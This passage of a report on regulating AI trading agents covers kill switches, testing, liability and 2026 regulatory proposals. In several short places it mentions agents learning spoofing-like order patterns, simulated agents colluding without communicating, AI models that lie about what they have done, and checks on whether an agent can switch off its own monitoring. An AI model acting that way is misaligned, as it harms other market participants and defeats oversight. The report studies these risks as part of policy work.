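The emergency measure, called a kill function, cancels a firm's orders but does not close the positions it already holds. To use it selectively, the firm must know which algorithm and which trader, desk or client is behind each order.

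Testing before use works best if a program changes only when somebody updates it. A firm must test and approve the program again after a substantial update, but an agent that adjusts its strategy after every trade may change thousands of times a day without any single change being substantial. The firm could freeze the approved agent and let a separate copy learn until the next approval.

This kind of testing works less well for language models. Even with fixed parameters, a model may trade differently after reading new documents or its own notes on earlier trades. An outside supplier may also update the model before the firm can repeat its tests, although the firm remains fully responsible for software it buys. An agent's limits are easier to test than its strategy. For example, the firm can check whether the agent can exceed its position limit or switch off its own monitoring.

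### Who is liable for an agent's trades

A regulated firm is responsible for its controls whatever its agent decides, and its managers may be too. Jonathan Hall, an external member of the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, discussed AI trading in his speech *Monsters in the deep?* (Hall, 2024). Global Trading reported that he warned that heads of trading would be held responsible if anything went wrong.

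Rules against market manipulation are harder to apply to AI agents because some offences depend on intent. Under US law, an order counts as spoofing only if the trader intended from the start to cancel it. An agent might learn by trial and error that placing large orders and quickly cancelling them moves prices in its favour. Prosecutors would struggle to show that any person intended this, although the firm could still be liable for poor supervision. EU law also prohibits orders that are likely to give misleading signals, so regulators there can penalise a firm without proving intent.

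Collusion raises a similar problem. US law against price-fixing requires an agreement, but the simulated traders in a study by Dou, Goldstein and Ji learned to compete less even though they did not communicate.

It is less clear who should pay when a private investor's own agent makes a mistake. Suppose the agent treats a forged tariff announcement as real and sells the investor's shares at a loss. The sale is a normal size and at the market price, so it passes the broker's checks. The investor might blame the broker, the agent's developer or the company that supplied the language model, and each could blame the investor's instructions.

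The Bank of England's *Financial Policy Committee Record* (2026), published on 26 November, calls for rapid answers on accountability, liability and redress for consumers' agents. It also calls for traceability, the ability to tell which agent acted, for whom and with what permissions. Some banks have already restricted outside agents' access to customers' accounts.

### What officials proposed in 2026

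Most of the measures that officials discussed in 2026 are a long way from becoming law:

| Measure | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Order checks by US brokers | Law |
| Testing, monitoring and kill functions in the EU and UK | Law |
| Reports on UK firms' important outside suppliers | Required from 18 March 2027 |
| International practices for adopting AI | Voluntary, draft published in June |
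| AI rules for US futures markets | Under consideration |
| Market-wide kill switch for AI trading | Being explored |
| Public-policy aims in agents' objectives | Being explored |

The last two ideas come from Breeden's speech in June at the European Central Bank's annual forum in Sintra, Portugal. She argued that regulators now need to ask whether the financial system can observe and contain what AI models do, as well as whether each firm uses its models well. One possible safeguard is to include public-policy aims in agents' objectives. Another is a measure like a circuit breaker or kill switch, which would limit or stop trading across the market if faulty AI models caused a "market meltdown". Breeden presented both as questions for research, including Project Logos, rather than as proposed rules.

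She also doubted that a person could realistically approve everything an agent does. In trading, someone who approves 500 orders an hour has about seven seconds for each, which is too little time to check the agent's reading of a court ruling. If the agent reads the ruling in 1.2 seconds, even a seven-second check removes most of its speed advantage.

A person can be accountable for an agent without approving each order. The Hong Kong Economic Journal, 信報財經新聞 (2026), reported that Breeden compared AI models to teenagers who lie about what they have done and said a human must be responsible for them. Many firms already let agents act without individual approval somewhere in their business. Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026) reports that in an October survey by the Bank and the Financial Conduct Authority, 46% of firms said they used agents that can act within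 set restrictions, but only 2% said they used agents with broad autonomy.

Hall returned to the subject in November, warning that autonomous trading agents could collude, amplify volatility and threaten the supply of liquidity, according to *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress* (Jakubowski, 2026). Simulations support the warning about collusion, and experiments with language models support the one about volatility. The best evidence on liquidity comes from the flash crashes, in which conventional programs and human dealers withdrew from the market.

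Two weeks later, the Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) noted that recent incidents had shown how hard it is to control agents, individually and in groups. The committee's record describes the use of agents in systemically important functions as still limited, but warns that agents can together destabilise a market even when each does what its owner intended. The committee wants firms to test whether agents keep to their objectives instead of assuming that they do. It also concluded that the authorities would need to assess whether system-wide safeguards were adequate, but did not choose a particular safeguard.

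Parliament's Treasury Committee had accused the Bank of taking a "wait-and-see" approach. The Bank rejected this in April and pointed to its scenario analysis and simulations (Insurance Journal, *Bank of England Says it Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System*, 2026). Hall had told the committee in October 2025 that the Bank saw no systemic risk from AI in markets (Commons, *BOE Currently Sees No Systemic AI Risk*). Research is a reasonable response while few agents trade, but it has not yet produced a safeguard the Bank could use if their numbers grew quickly.

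In the United States, CFTC chair Michael Selig said in May that the agency might regulate the use of AI by exchanges and other firms it oversees (Corso, 2026, *CFTC's Selig Says AI Regulations May Be On The Horizon*). The CFTC then held a public forum on 28 October. The agenda included the question of which CFTC requirements apply when an agent trades on someone's behalf (EconoTimes, 2026, *CFTC to Examine Super Intelligence Trading Agents at Oct. 28 Forum*). The EconoTimes article reports no decision, and the panellists it lists came mainly from companies and industry groups.

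At the forum, Selig asked who is accountable for software that trades for its users, giving the example of a refrigerator that invests in the cryptocurrency Ether, according to EconoTimes' *CFTC Chair Selig Raises Accountability Questions for Crypto-Trading Agents* (2026). Law360's *CFTC's Selig Vows 'Grounded' Oversight Of Agentic Finance* reports that he promised a "grounded" approach and asked the industry for its views. Risk.net's *AI governance rules coming soon, says CFTC chair* reports that he has also said rules on AI governance are coming.

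### International recommendations

In June, the Financial Stability Board (2026), which coordinates financial regulation among major economies, published 12 draft practices for adopting AI. It cannot make them binding, but it strongly encourages financial institutions' boards and senior managers to consult them. Four concern governance, six the development and use of AI, and two cyber and supplier risks, according to RegTech Analyst's *FSB sets AI guidelines for global financial institutions*. The practices include human oversight and explainability, the ability to give reasons for a model's output (Orrick's *Financial Stability Board publishes report on ‘sound’ AI practices for financial institutions*, 2026). The consultation closed on 22 July, and the final report is due in October (Financial Institutions News, 2026).

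These practices could make individual agents more reliable. They would do less to prevent different firms' agents from responding alike, because even a well-governed firm cannot see which models its competitors use.

The IMF addressed this more directly in its October 2024 report. It recommended that regulators and exchanges check whether circuit breakers and margin rules, which set the collateral traders must post against losses, could cope with AI-driven crashes. Research on trading halts supports reviewing circuit breakers, although none of it isolates crashes caused by AI agents.

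The IMF also recommended that investment funds and other non-bank firms disclose more about their use of AI, and that firms map the data, models and technology they depend on. These recommendations are based on judgement rather than tests, but regulators lack this information and need it to find out how many firms share a model. The UK's new reports on outside suppliers should provide some of it.

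In the simulations that Goldstein discussed at Sintra, algorithms restrained competition without exchanging messages. If this happens in real markets, supervisors would not detect it by searching for messages and would have to look for unusually high profits or prices that respond too little to news. Restricting what algorithms can remember might prevent price-trigger strategies, which depend on past prices, but it would not correct the learning error that also made the simulated traders too cautious. No regulator has tested either approach in a real market.

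### Public aims in an agent's objective

An agent's developer could include harm to others in the score that the agent tries to maximise:

score = owner's profit − k × cost to other traders

The number k sets how much weight the agent gives to that cost. Suppose an agent can sell a large position in 20 minutes or over five hours. The fast sale earns its owner $50,000 more but costs other traders an extra $200,000. The agent sells quickly if k is zero and slowly if k is above 0.25.

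Few owners would choose to give up the $50,000, so the measure would need a rule and a way to check compliance. The cost to others is also hard to estimate during a crash, when it matters most. If every agent received the same penalty for moving prices, they might all stop trading at the same time, and a falling market would lose its buyers.

A language model's objective may simply be a written instruction, such as to avoid worsening a sharp fall in prices. Hansen and Lee's experiment suggests that specific instructions can have a large effect, since their models began copying other traders once they were told when copying was profitable. But an instruction is easier to ignore or misread than a position limit, so it could only supplement the existing controls.

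### Would an AI kill switch work?

A market-wide kill switch could stop all trading, like a circuit breaker, or only the trading of AI agents. Stopping only the agents would let everyone else keep trading, but the exchange or regulator would need to know that AI had caused the problem. Investigators took almost five months to report on the crash of May 2010 and about nine months to report on the October 2014 swing in US Treasuries, and they still could not identify what had started the 2014 swing.

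Automatic detection would also produce false alarms. Suppose a market has 100 sharp moves a year and faulty AI causes one of them. A detector that catches 95% of AI failures and wrongly reacts to 5% of other moves would stop the agents about six times a year, five of them by mistake. A person could review each alarm first, but that could be too slow, since sterling fell nearly 10% in about 40 seconds in 2016. A simpler trigger, such as a price limit, would not require finding the cause, but the switch would then be an ordinary circuit breaker.

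The switch would also have to recognise AI orders. EU venues already require firms to mark algorithmic orders and identify the algorithm, and CME requires orders to show whether a person or a program entered them. Neither label distinguishes a language model from a fixed program. Regulators could require a label that does, but they would have to define an AI order. In the most common arrangement that FMSB found, a model makes forecasts and a conventional algorithm places the orders. A language model might also write a fixed program the day before a release and play no part in the trading. With private investors, a broker may not know whether the customer or an agent sent an order.

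Stopping AI agents could make a price fall worse if they are also buying. In the order book from the first section, selling 600 contracts pushes the price down to $99.97. Suppose AI agents account for half of the selling and 80% of the bids at each price. If the switch stops them all, only 300 contracts remain to be sold, but the three best bids shrink from 200, 300 and 400 contracts to 40, 60 and 80. If the bid at each further cent down is 20 contracts larger than the last, the price falls to $99.95. A selective switch helps only if it removes a larger share of the selling than of the buying.

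A regulator could try to bar agents from trading against other traders' quotes while leaving the agents' own quotes in the market. The agents would then have to be free to cancel or change their quotes, or other traders could trade against them at outdated prices as news arrived. Many agents would probably cancel. The ban would also leave an agent unhedged if it had just bought futures and was about to sell a matching fund.

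Banks are one place to apply such a stop. Jackson, in *Frenemies at the gates*, a Bank of England speech, explains that specialist trading firms often rely on banks to execute, settle and finance their trades. A bank could cut off a firm whose agent had failed, but this might remove an important market maker. If one bank cut off several market makers, the market would lose more liquidity.

National borders also limit any switch. British authorities can give orders to exchanges and firms they regulate, but they can't halt S&P 500 futures in Chicago or currency trading between dealers around the world. Agents stopped in one market could continue in another, and traders elsewhere could lose a price they rely on, as may have happened with sterling in 2016.

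Regulators could instead ask the company that supplies a model to stop serving trading firms. That would affect customers in several countries at once, but not firms that run openly available models on their own computers. The UK can supervise suppliers that it designates as critical to the financial system, and the Treasury named five more on 17 November. The Financial Policy Committee expects this regime to address only part of the risk from advanced AI.

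A kill switch for each firm avoids many of these problems, and the EU already requires one. The firm knows which orders its agent sent, and the rest of the market can keep trading when the firm stops its agent. If many agents fail together, a brief halt for everyone followed by an auction looks safer than a selective stop, because a selective stop could remove buyers while sellers keep trading. The halt would still need coordination across related markets.

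### The case against new rules

Many people in the industry, and some regulators, think the existing rules are enough. An erroneous order does the same damage whether a language model or a spreadsheet produced it, and order limits stop it either way. AI-specific rules would also need a definition of AI, which firms could avoid by redesigning or relabelling their systems. The Financial Conduct Authority said in 2025 that it did not plan extra rules for AI and would rely on its existing framework.

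John Lothian News reports that Don Wilson, founder of the trading firm DRW, urged the US government to let AI companies release their newest models as soon as they can, arguing that this "reduces risk to the markets". He was discussing the release of models, not controls on trading. DRW could profit from better models, but wider access could also prevent a few firms from being the only ones with the best models for reading official releases.

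New rules could also favour large firms, because much of the cost of compliance is fixed. If testing and reporting cost $2 million a year, they would take 20% of the profit of a firm that makes $10 million in profit, but 0.2% for one that makes $1 billion. Regulators want agents to be more diverse, but agents may become less diverse if small firms leave the market or all buy the same approved system.

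These are good reasons not to require a special licence for every trading agent. They are weaker reasons to reject rules for many firms failing together, because current controls mostly apply to one firm at a time. Breeden questioned whether technology-neutral rules remain sufficient, partly because they were not designed for autonomous agents. Regulators could still respond without singling out AI, for example by requiring firms to report any outside model or signal that drives a large share of their trading.

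Exempting small firms from such a rule would reduce its cost but leave a gap, because fifty small firms using the same model can sell as much as one large firm. Regulators could instead collect the information from brokers and model suppliers, which are fewer and already know their customers.
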